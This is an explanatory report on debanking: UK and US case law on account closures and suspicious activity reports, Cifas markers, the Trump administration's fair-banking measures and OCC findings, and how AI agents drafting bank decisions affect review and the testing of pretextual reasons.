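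In *Lonsdale v National Westminster Bank* (2018), NatWest argued that information about its decisions to freeze Lonsdale's accounts was not his personal data, and that an exemption for preventing crime applied even if it was. The High Court rejected the bank's approach to personal data. Information that a bank uses to decide whether to report customers or freeze their accounts relates to those customers. By the same reasoning, an AI agent's summary of a customer should count as personal data, and the customer is well placed to spot a false statement in it.

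The judge left the exemption to be decided at trial because she could not assess it without seeing the documents. Kingsley Napley concluded that the exemption is unlikely to cover a historic SAR, which goes further than the ruling. The offshore law firm Mourant takes the opposite view in *Data protection vs proceeds of crime* and expects that a data request will generally not oblige a bank to hand over a SAR. A customer whose bank withholds too much can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office or ask a court to order disclosure.

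### Lonsdale v National Westminster Bank

Lonsdale learned more by suing NatWest for breach of contract, breach of data protection law and defamation. He had seven accounts with the bank for his personal finances and property business. NatWest froze one for eight days in March 2017 and all seven that December, each time while it reported a suspicion. It later reopened them but gave him 60 days' notice that it would close them.

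NatWest referred to its SARs in its written defence. Court rules normally allow one side to inspect a document that the other side mentions in this way. NatWest objected that the reports were confidential and that showing them might amount to tipping off. The judge, Karen Steyn QC, found no evidence for either concern, since the reports were about 16 and 7 months old. She ordered NatWest to let Lonsdale inspect them and gave the National Crime Agency 14 days to object.

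She also refused to decide the contract claim for either side without a trial. That claim depended on whether the bank's staff had genuinely suspected that the money was criminal. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Lonsdale v National Westminster Bank plc* (2019), the bank has to prove that they did, but the suspicion does not have to be reasonable. A bank can therefore win even if its suspicion was mistaken.

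The parties settled, so no court decided whether NatWest had been entitled to act. In Legal Futures' *Barrister wins right to see reports his bank made to police*, Lonsdale said the agency was content for him to see the reports. He could not reveal their contents, but said he still had "no understanding as to why the bank took the action that it did".

The requirement that a suspicion be genuine could matter more as AI agents draft reports. A customer could argue that an employee signed the report without reading it, so nobody at the bank suspected anything. The bank would answer that the employee read the agent's conclusion and believed it. That answer would probably succeed if the employee had read even a short summary, because the suspicion doesn't have to be reasonable. It would be harder for the bank to explain a record showing that the employee never opened the file.

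### N v Royal Bank of Scotland

The next year the High Court considered a case in which RBS had closed a customer's accounts without notice. The customer, N, was a money services business with about 60 active accounts at the bank. Its main accounts handled around £700 million a year, according to Kingsley Napley's *De-banking* (2019). In September 2015 RBS froze several sub-accounts belonging to N's clients because it suspected investment fraud. By October it knew that N was providing services to nine "boiler rooms", which sell fake investments, and that money from the suspect accounts had mixed with other funds in N's main accounts.

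Someone then tried to pay £500,000 into a main account, apparently to get round the freeze. RBS froze the main accounts and ended the relationship immediately. Its contract required 60 days' notice unless the bank "considers there are exceptional circumstances", according to A&O Shearman's *Bank terminates customer relationship without notice* (2019).

N argued that RBS suspected N's clients rather than N, and had not investigated how far the funds had mixed. It also argued that RBS had at least six less drastic options, such as ring-fencing the suspect money, operating the accounts manually or asking the National Crime Agency for consent each day. The court rejected these arguments. N's weak controls had made laundering possible, whether or not N knew about it. With about 150 transactions a day, RBS could not practicably investigate each one, as Addleshaw Goddard's *N v The Royal Bank of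 Scotland Plc [2019] EWHC 1770 (Comm)* explains. Keeping the accounts open during a notice period would have required RBS to ask the agency for consent repeatedly.

Mayer Brown (2019) concluded from the court's ruling that when several responses are reasonable, a customer has no claim merely because the bank chose closure in good faith. The law therefore does not require a bank to rule out every alternative before closing an account, whereas the European Banking Authority's guidelines do.

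The RBS ruling helps a bank less if nobody there considered the customer's case. At RBS, the director of financial crime, who was also the group's money laundering reporting officer, made the decision after careful consideration and after consulting others. The contract depended on what the bank "considers", and the court found that RBS had considered the matter rationally and in good faith. A customer could argue that a bank has not considered the matter if it approves an AI agent's recommendation without anyone reading it. The court did not have to decide whether RBS also had to act proportionately or with a correct understanding of the law, because the circumstances were exceptional in any case. N had permission to appeal by November 2019.

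### Asking a court to stop a closure

A lawsuit takes far longer than a notice period, so some customers ask the court for an injunction to keep the account open in the meantime. At an earlier stage of N's case, the Court of Appeal said that such an injunction would be exceptional, according to Mondaq's *N v The Royal Bank of Scotland plc*.

The High Court's *Yasin Al-Yasin v Starling Bank Limited* (2025) shows how little a court may examine at such a hearing. Starling had given Al-Yasin 28 days' notice and then two more weeks, although its terms required two months unless it suspected him of using the account for crime. He received disability payments into the account and represented himself by audio link on the day it was due to close. Until that morning, Starling had said it could not disclose its reasons. During the hearing, its barrister told the judge that the National Crime Agency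 had confirmed that a suspicious activity report (SAR) about the account existed.

The judge accepted this as a complete defence to the contract claim, provided Starling confirmed it in a witness statement within 48 hours. He did not read the report, and the judgment does not make clear who had made it. Al-Yasin had no chance to answer the suspicion. The judge had other reasons to refuse the order, including the lack of any recent attempt to open another account, and Starling had agreed to pay out the balance. But the existence of a SAR alone decided whether the bank could close the account without proper notice.

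A customer who applies for an injunction should bring proof of where the money came from. Michael Harvey, a struck-off solicitor, failed to get Santander to unfreeze his account because he had produced no documents suggesting the deposits were legitimate, as Legal Futures' *Court refuses to unfreeze struck-off solicitor's 'client account'* reported.

A customer who mainly wants a court to declare the bank wrong, and has no substantial loss to recover, may never get a trial about whether the bank's suspicion was right. Revolut closed Ildar Uzbekov's account in 2020 after adverse media reports and suspicions of money laundering. Three years later, he claimed only nominal damages and declarations that Revolut had broken the contract. According to the High Court, Revolut accepted that the contract claim raised factual issues fit for trial but called the case wasteful. TLT's *Account closure claim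 struck out by High Court* (2024) reports that the court struck out the claim as an abuse of process.

### The United States

A US customer can ask the bank to reconsider, but federal law sets no general procedure or deadline for appealing a closure. The customer can also complain to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau or, for a national bank, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. These agencies generally pass the complaint to the bank and seek a response, but unlike the UK ombudsman, they do not settle individual contract disputes. A complaint forwarded by a regulator may still reach a more senior team than a call to customer service, and that team can reopen the case.

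Customers who sue in the United States face several barriers. Many account agreements let the bank end the relationship, send disputes to private arbitration and prohibit class actions. Federal law also protects a bank from liability for filing a SAR and for not telling the customer about it, although courts disagree on whether the bank must have acted in good faith. This protection does not automatically excuse a bank that breaks its contract or keeps a customer's money. A customer cannot inspect the SAR even after suing, so Lonsdale's success would be impossible in an American court, but the customer can seek the underlying payment records.

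Kyle Horn, who owns a precious-metals business in San Diego, is suing to recover money from a closed bank account and to win protections for other customers. *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) reports Horn as saying that Bank of America suddenly closed the account, which held about $50,000, and nearly ruined his business. The money was still frozen eighteen months later, in October 2026. Whatever the bank suspected, closing the account does not explain why it should hold the balance for so long, and a court can examine that delay even if the contract allowed the closure.

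A court can examine more of a bank's decision where a statute requires the bank to investigate. In August 2026 a federal court in California allowed claims by more than 100,000 people over Bank of America's pandemic benefit cards to go to trial, according to the Daily Journal's *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud* (2026). The bank had used an automated filter to reject fraud claims and freeze cards. The surviving claims include one under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which requires banks to investigate payments that customers report as unauthorised, so a court can ask whether the filter's output counted as an investigation. The claimants also seek triple and punitive damages, according to their lawyers' *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America's Summary Judgment Motion* (Altshuler Berzon). The case has taken almost six years to reach this stage. No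 comparable statute requires a bank to investigate before it closes an ordinary account.

### Fraud markers at other banks

Successfully challenging a closure at one bank may not help if other banks can see a warning about the customer. In the UK, a Cifas marker for misusing an account can stay on the shared database for six years. Lawyers writing on Mondaq (2024) also list compliance databases, which collect news reports and sanctions information, among the obstacles for people who have lost accounts.

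A bank needs stronger evidence to file a Cifas marker than to close an account, and suspicion is not enough. Under Cifas's rules, the bank must have reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed or attempted fraud or another financial crime, with evidence clear enough to support a report to the police. If a student unknowingly receives stolen money, for example, the bank may be entitled to close the account but should not file a marker. A customer can therefore lose a challenge to the closure and still have the marker removed.

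To do so, the customer should:

1. Ask Cifas for a free copy of their data, which names the organisation that filed the marker and the type of conduct.
2. Complain to that organisation and send evidence, such as the messages from whoever arranged the payment.
3. If it refuses, ask Cifas to review the marker.
4. If that fails, take the complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can tell the bank to remove the marker.

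Information can also reach another bank without a marker. Halifax did not give Al-Yasin an account and told him to ask Starling about its reasons. Starling said it had sent Halifax nothing directly, and that Halifax would have seen the restriction on his account during the switching process. The judge found no evidence that Starling had misled Halifax and doubted that the complaint gave Al-Yasin a legal claim. A customer can avoid this by applying for a new account without using the switching service.

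In the United States, when a consumer disputes an entry at one of the specialist agencies that record account problems, the agency normally has 30 days to investigate. It usually asks the bank that supplied the information to check it, and a bank that looks only at its original file may confirm its own mistake.

### Who looks at the evidence again

| Route | What it can test | Fresh look at the source records? |
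|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the bank | The whole decision | Only if the bank tells the handler to go back to them |
| Financial Ombudsman Service | Fairness, notice, procedure and the evidence behind the reason | Possible, since it can obtain statements and contact notes |
| Data request | Nothing directly | By the customer, as far as the bank discloses them |
| UK court | Contractual rights and whether the bank's suspicion was genuine | Possible at trial, unlikely at an urgent hearing |
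| Complaint to a US regulator | Mainly whether the bank responds and follows the rules | Depends on the bank |
| US lawsuit | Mainly the contract, or a statutory duty to investigate | Possible if the case gets past the contract's limits |
| Challenge to a Cifas marker | Whether the evidence of fraud is strong enough | Likely if the ombudsman takes the case |

Most of these routes are better at identifying procedural failures, such as a late letter, than mistaken suspicions. The ombudsman comes closest to reviewing the decision independently, because it can read confidential evidence and obtain the account records. But it accepts that banks have wide freedom to close accounts, and it may decide after the customer has moved elsewhere. Courts can compel a bank to produce more evidence, but they mostly consider whether the bank was entitled to act on its suspicion.

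The bank's complaint team is the only one that can routinely review whether the customer should have lost the account, but it is also the most likely to rely on the file that led to the closure. If an AI agent drafts the answer to the complaint from that file, the answer will probably agree with the original recommendation without adding evidence that the closure was right. A bank could avoid this by giving the complaint handler the statements, identity documents and customer's explanation first, and the agent's summary only after the handler has written down a provisional view.

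## US debanking politics and the claim that financial crime is a pretext

In the United States, the political argument about account closures is mainly about motive. President Donald Trump's administration accuses large banks of turning customers away because of their politics, their religion or a lawful but unpopular business. The banks reply that the law requires them to screen customers for financial crime and that regulators pushed them to be cautious. When a bank says it closed an account over money laundering and the customer calls that a pretext, outsiders struggle to judge the dispute because the bank holds the evidence and must keep any suspicious activity report (SAR) secret. This secrecy makes it harder for an honest bank to defend itself, and it also protects banks that lie about their reasons.

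### Executive Order 14331

Trump signed Executive Order 14331, "Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans", in August 2025. It directs federal banking regulators to identify institutions whose policies "require, encourage or otherwise influence" debanking over political or religious beliefs or lawful business activities, and to remedy past cases (Cooley, *OCC Releases Initial Findings From Debanking Review*). The regulators had until 5 December 2025 to complete their reviews (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *OCC Issues Preliminary Findings on Its Supervisory Review of Large Banks*, 2025).

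According to *The Debanking Minefield* (2026), an overview by the law firm Spencer Fane, the order's definition of debanking covers any restriction on access to services. Adding a layer of approval can therefore count as debanking, just as closing an account can. The Small Business Administration, which backs loans to small firms, also told lenders to stop debanking, review their past conduct, report their findings and reinstate customers. The Federal Trade Commission sent warning letters to major payment networks.

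The administration wants banks to base these decisions on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses" rather than politics. Applied to financial crime, this standard rules out some common practices. A "three strikes" policy, which counts suspicious activity reports (SARs), is objective but not individualized, because it ignores what the reports contain about the customer. An investigator's unexplained unease may be specific to one customer, but nobody else can check it, so it isn't objective.

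A risk score could arguably meet the standard, however, because software calculates it separately for each customer, applies the same criteria to everyone and estimates a risk. The standard describes the analysis a bank should make but does not require a person to make it.

### The preliminary findings of December 2025

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) examined the nine largest national banks it supervises: JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citibank, Wells Fargo, U.S. Bank, Capital One, PNC, TD and BMO. The OCC (2025) reported in its preliminary findings that the banks restricted services to nine sectors between 2020 and 2023, including coal, Arctic oil and gas, firearms, private prisons, payday lending, tobacco, adult entertainment, political campaigns and digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. A restriction could be a refusal to lend or only a requirement that staff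 get approval from senior colleagues.

For most of these sectors, the banks had written down their motives. One bank's policy singled out sectors with "heightened media, activist, or political scrutiny". Another restricted activities that were legal but contrary to its values. Banks often attributed their restrictions on digital assets, however, to financial crime. That explanation is plausible because criminals do use cryptocurrencies to launder money, but banks could also use it to hide a dislike of the industry. The OCC listed the restrictions but did not establish which explanation was right.

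Some banks also had policies that could trigger a closer review of customers who had received bad press. Reputational and financial crime concerns are easiest to confuse in these reviews, because financial crime teams also search the news. An article about an embezzlement charge may bear on the source of a customer's money, whereas an article about a protest outside the customer's office does not. A bank can record both as "adverse media", so an outsider would have to read the article to see what crime, if any, it alleges.

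Adam Levitin, a professor of law and finance at Georgetown University, called the OCC's findings a "nothing burger" in a blog post that Banking Dive quoted. He argued that the OCC had found closer review of some lines of business but no denial of services, and that the banks' conduct was "100% legal". In his view, US law has no general category of "unlawful debanking", although closing an account because of the customer's race is illegal.

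Levitin's factual point was fair in December, when the OCC had published extracts from policies but no individual decisions. It is weaker now that the OCC has described customers whom banks turned away. The legal point still holds for most account closures. Lenders may not discriminate by religion when they grant credit, but federal law generally lets a bank close a checking account over the customer's politics. A customer who proves that the stated reason was a pretext may therefore lose in court.

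The banks also had reason to feel that regulators had changed the rules. Until 2025, OCC examiners treated reputation as one of the risks a bank had to manage. The law firm Winston & Strawn, in Mondaq's *OCC Releases Preliminary Findings From Debanking Investigation*, described banks as caught between following today's requirements and later facing consequences from the same regulators for following them.

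### The rule on reputation risk

The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, ended that practice with a joint rule on 7 April 2026. The rule bars both agencies from criticising a bank or acting against it on the basis of reputation risk. It also bars them from requiring or encouraging a bank to close an account over someone's political, social, cultural or religious views, or over constitutionally protected speech (OCC, *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prohibit Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators*, 2026). The rule took effect on 9 June 2026, according to Spencer Fane.

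The agencies' main argument was that supervisors have little ability to predict which customers will damage a bank's reputation badly enough to threaten its soundness, whereas they can measure credit risk and liquidity risk more objectively (OCC, 2026). That is a good reason for examiners to disregard reputation, but it can still matter to a bank, which can lose depositors and staff because of the customers it serves.

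The rule binds only the two regulators, so banks can still drop a customer for fear of bad publicity. It also doesn't end anti-money-laundering supervision. An examiner who disapproves of a payday lender can no longer cite the risk to the bank's reputation, but can still ask repeatedly how the bank monitors payday lenders for money laundering. Even if those questions are entirely proper, they may lead the bank to drop the customer.

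The word "solely" in the rule makes such cases harder to judge. The agencies may not encourage a closure solely because of a customer's lawful but politically disfavoured business. If an examiner dislikes the industry but also has a genuine concern about money laundering, the business is no longer the only reason.

Banks have a similar incentive to change their language. The government now criticizes them for closing accounts over reputation risk, while financial crime remains an accepted reason. A bank that used to write "reputation risk" in a file can write "financial crime risk" instead, and will then appear in its figures to have stopped closing accounts over reputation.

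### The report of October 2026

The OCC published its fuller report on 14 October 2026. It had reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints and received about 50,000 documents from the nine banks, totalling some 420,000 pages, according to *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026), which closely follows the agency's announcement. The number of complaints does not show how many people lost an account over their beliefs.

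The cases involve customers on both sides of US politics. Brown (2026) reports in *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* that in 2021 PNC refused a credit line to a media company whose conservative owners worried some of the bank's staff. One employee called the owners' public views "very contrary to PNC's beliefs/values". Capital One declined to serve organisations that supported abortion rights, a public education group whose political arm had endorsed Democrats, and a gun rights organisation.

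JPMorgan Chase repeatedly declined to provide commercial services to a conservative retailer between 2021 and 2023. Employees later altered internal bank records to remove references to the retailer's political orientation. In another case, a bank-owned payment processor closed the account of a merchant who sold Trump merchandise (Mullick, 2026, *OCC says nine largest US banks engaged in debanking practices*).

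Surveys of the reasons banks record may undercount political closures. At JPMorgan, such a survey would have missed the retailer's politics once staff had edited the file. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority mostly asked firms what reasons they had recorded, and found no account that a firm had closed primarily over political views. The OCC read internal documents and found employees discussing customers' politics. The difference in findings may reflect the regulators' methods as well as any difference in how the two countries' banks behave.

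Comptroller Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, said the report provided "irrefutable evidence" that the largest banks had discriminated against customers. The evidence looks strong for some of the named cases, but the OCC's finding about the nine banks as a group was more cautious. It found that all nine had policies that may have led to refusals or limits on service. The OCC acknowledged that it could not measure how widespread debanking was or what it had cost customers. Not every case established discrimination. For example, TD Bank worried about the views of a nonprofit that opposed immigration, but the nonprofit withdrew its application for a pandemic relief loan because it did not qualify.

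Most of the cases Brown describes in CBS News' *Top U.S. banks dropped customers over political and religious views, regulator says* (2026) involve loans or services that a bank refused to provide, although the headline attributes to the OCC a finding that banks dropped customers. Brown describes no case in which the OCC showed that a bank had falsely cited money laundering as its reason. The OCC did warn that banks could use compliance as a "pretext" for rejecting customers, but it accepted that anti-money-laundering rules can justify a refusal. The published cases show that some banks had political motives, but they are much weaker evidence that banks disguised those motives as concern about financial crime.

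*OCC Comptroller Gould* (2026) reports that Gould also criticized bank bureaucracies for creating "procedural frictions that achieved the same result" as cutting customers off. A financial crime team can do this by asking for one document after another until the customer gives up. This leaves no closure decision for the bank to explain or the customer to challenge.

JPMorgan replied that its policies prohibit political and religious discrimination and that it had improved its practices. It agreed with the administration that years of regulatory scrutiny had made the industry too cautious. Several other banks left the response to the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks. The institute supported efforts to prevent discrimination as long as banks could still manage risk, and welcomed supervision that focuses on "material financial risk". Mullick reports that the banks had earlier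 attributed their restrictions to pressure from regulators, financial crime concerns and risk management.

Blaming regulators is convenient for the banks, but it has some support, since the 2026 rule would have been unnecessary if the agencies had never criticised banks over reputation. Regulatory pressure explains restrictions on whole sectors better than it explains the PNC employee's comment about the bank's own values. However, the OCC was carrying out a presidential order that had assumed the problem existed. In November, Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump's fingerprints on OCC's 'debanking' report* (2026) reported that experts saw political motives in the findings and considered reputation risk very real.

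The report brought no fines. Gould doubted that the banks' own reforms would be enough and said the OCC would consider further changes to its rules and supervision.

### How to test a stated reason

A bank's reason for closing an account can be accurate and still be a pretext. Suppose a manager wants to get rid of a controversial customer and asks an AI agent to search ten years of payments for anything suspicious. If the agent checks 20 independent red flags, each of which appears in 5% of honest accounts, the chance of finding at least one in an honest customer's account is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The bank can then cite a real payment that matched a red flag, even though it only searched for one because the customer was controversial.

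To judge whether financial crime was a pretext, an outsider can therefore ask whether the bank would have closed the account of a customer with the same payments but different politics and look for evidence in several places.

The order of events is often the easiest thing to check. If the bank raised an alert and questioned the customer in March, and the political controversy began in June, the controversy cannot have caused the inquiry, though it may have influenced the outcome. If an employee decided to close the account on Monday and the AI agent collected the suspicious payments on Tuesday, those payments cannot have been the reason for the decision. Software usually records these times, so a bank that keeps its logs can show which event came first.

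Bank of America tried to revive its relationship with a private prison customer after Trump returned to office, although the risk to the bank's reputation had changed little. This suggests the bank was responding to the political climate. A bank that drops a financial crime concern when a new government takes office should be able to point to new evidence about the customer's payments.

Comparing similar customers is more powerful, but it takes data. Suppose a bank serves 1,000 campaign groups and 10,000 other small organisations, with the following results over a year:

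| | Campaign groups | Other organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Customers with a financial crime alert | 100 (10%) | 500 (5%) |
| Accounts closed after an alert | 30 | 50 |
| Share of all customers who lost an account | 3% | 0.5% |
| Share of customers with an alert who lost an account | 30% | 10% |

Campaign groups lose their accounts six times as often as other organisations. The bank's software raises alerts on them twice as often, perhaps because many small donations resemble a laundering pattern. Once an account has an alert, the bank is three times as likely to close it if it belongs to a campaign group. The campaign groups' alerts may have been more serious, so the figures do not yet prove bias. The next step is to compare files that describe similar payments. If reviewers asked the other organisations for invoices but closed the campaign groups' accounts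 without asking anything, the seriousness of the alerts does not explain the difference.

A single customer cannot run this test, because only the bank has the data, which only the government can easily demand. *DOJ subpoenas banks in widening Trump campaign against debanking* (Ni, 2026) reports that federal prosecutors were seeking records and account closure data from banks in June 2026. Even prosecutors would find it difficult to group customers by their politics, which banks do not normally record. They would have to infer a customer's politics from what the customer does or says in public.

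Customers can check a specific explanation. US regulators confirmed in September 2026 that banks may discuss suspicious payments with a customer as long as they do not reveal a suspicious activity report. Pratt (2026), in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, argues that regulators should require specific explanations. A dishonest bank could still give a detailed but insincere reason, but committing to particular facts at the time would make it harder to give a different reason if the customer later sued.

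### The Trump lawsuits

In January 2026, Trump sued JPMorgan Chase and its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, alleging that the bank had closed his accounts for political reasons. JPMorgan denies the allegation, and the dispute was unresolved when Brown reported on it in October.

The case against Capital One is more directly about financial crime. In mid-2021 the bank closed about 385 accounts connected to the Trump Organization, the president's son Eric Trump and affiliated businesses, including a winery, a bottled-water company and a golf course developer. These customers had banked with Capital One for more than a decade. The bank says it closed the accounts over money laundering concerns. In an amended complaint in July 2026, the companies alleged that it wanted to distance itself from Donald Trump after the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 and invented the money laundering explanation afterwards.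 Cushing (2026), a writer for the technology blog Techdirt who is openly hostile to Trump, reports that Capital One responded with a motion to dismiss the case. The motion was pending in early August 2026.

The date of the closures fits either explanation. A bank that wanted to distance itself could have spent several months deciding how, and an anti-money-laundering review of so many accounts would also take months. Records from before 6 January would be much better evidence. The companies' claim that the bank invented its concern would look weak if investigators had already questioned particular payments in 2020, and strong if the first mention of money laundering came after the bank had decided to close the accounts.

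The number of accounts also raises the question of whether the bank assessed each one individually. A winery and a golf course developer receive money from different people for different things, so suspicious payments at one would not automatically justify closing the other's account. Common ownership might justify closing both if money moved between the companies or the same people controlled the payments. A bank that had assessed each account should be able to explain the link for each business.

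A ruling on the motion to dismiss is unlikely to settle why Capital One closed the accounts. At that stage a US court generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. The bank could win because its contract let it close the accounts for any reason, without the court ever examining its real reason. If the case continues, the companies can demand internal emails and payment records, but not SARs, which the bank is forbidden to produce even if they contain its best evidence.

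### Closures linked to immigration policy

While the administration was pressing banks to keep customers, its restrictive immigration policies may have given them a reason to drop others. Berry (2026) reports in *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* that more than 20,000 consumers had their accounts abruptly closed in the months before June 2026. Experts believed that financial institutions were responding to these policies.

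This is the experts' interpretation of the banks' behaviour, but a rise in fraud or a change in one bank's software could also produce a sudden wave of closures. The tests for political motive also apply here. If the closures were a response to immigration policy, they should have begun after the policy changed and fallen more heavily on immigrants than on other customers with similar payments. An internal instruction that mentioned immigration enforcement would be better evidence.

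If the experts are right, a bank that fears trouble with the government over immigrant customers may close their accounts and record the reason as incomplete identity checks or unacceptable financial crime risk. Some of those reasons may be accurate, because a customer with an expired visa may have no current document to show. But the bank could have asked for another document, and its decision not to would reflect the political climate more than the customer's conduct.

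The rule on reputation risk does little for these customers. It protects people from regulators who object to their views, speech or lawful business, but an immigrant may lose an account without having expressed any view.

Banks therefore risk criticism for rejecting customers and penalties for missing crime. Bank of America faced both in October 2026, when the OCC named it in the debanking report and it faced heavy penalties over anti-money-laundering failures. A cautious bank will keep a file that could justify its decision against either charge, which may make the decision more careful or only better documented.

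### Whether customers gain a review or an appeal

None of the federal measures requires a person to review a financial crime exit, and none gives the customer a general right to appeal.

| Measure | Whom it directs or binds | Human review of a financial crime exit | Appeal for the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14331 | Federal agencies | Not required | None |
| Small Business Administration mandate | Lenders in its programmes | Review of past debanking, with no general rule for future exits | Possible reinstatement, but no general right to appeal |
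| Reputation risk rule | The OCC and the FDIC | Not required | None |
| OCC findings of 2025 and 2026 | Nobody directly, though they influence supervision | Not required | None |
| September 2026 joint statement | Nobody; it clarifies what banks may say | Not required | None, but an explanation may help a complaint |

The Small Business Administration's mandate comes closest to a remedy because it requires lenders to look for past political closures and take those customers back. But a lender may miss closures recorded as "money laundering risk", so the customers who most strongly suspect a pretext will be the hardest to find.

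The OCC has also improved how it takes in complaints and added instructions to its consumer website on how to report debanking. More complaints may help it notice a pattern at a particular bank, but the examiners who study that pattern do not decide whether an individual customer should get an account back.

New legislation could go further. Spencer Fane describes a growing number of proposed state laws on fair access to banking, while the industry wants a single federal law to override them. How much these laws help a customer accused of financial crime will depend on what they require. Under a ban on political discrimination, the customer has to prove the bank's motive, whereas a duty to explain the closure, or to have someone new examine the evidence, would help even a customer who doesn't know the motive.

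The OCC's criticism of the banks may also encourage more automation. It found that they "largely lacked clear and measurable standards and objective risk-based criteria" for judging reputation. A bank that sought such standards for financial crime could replace its investigators' judgement with a score and a fixed threshold. That would make it harder for an employee to drop a customer over politics. But a score that relies heavily on a customer's occupation or links to a foreign country is as measurable as one based on payments. An innocent customer above the threshold would still need a person who can review the evidence and overrule the score.
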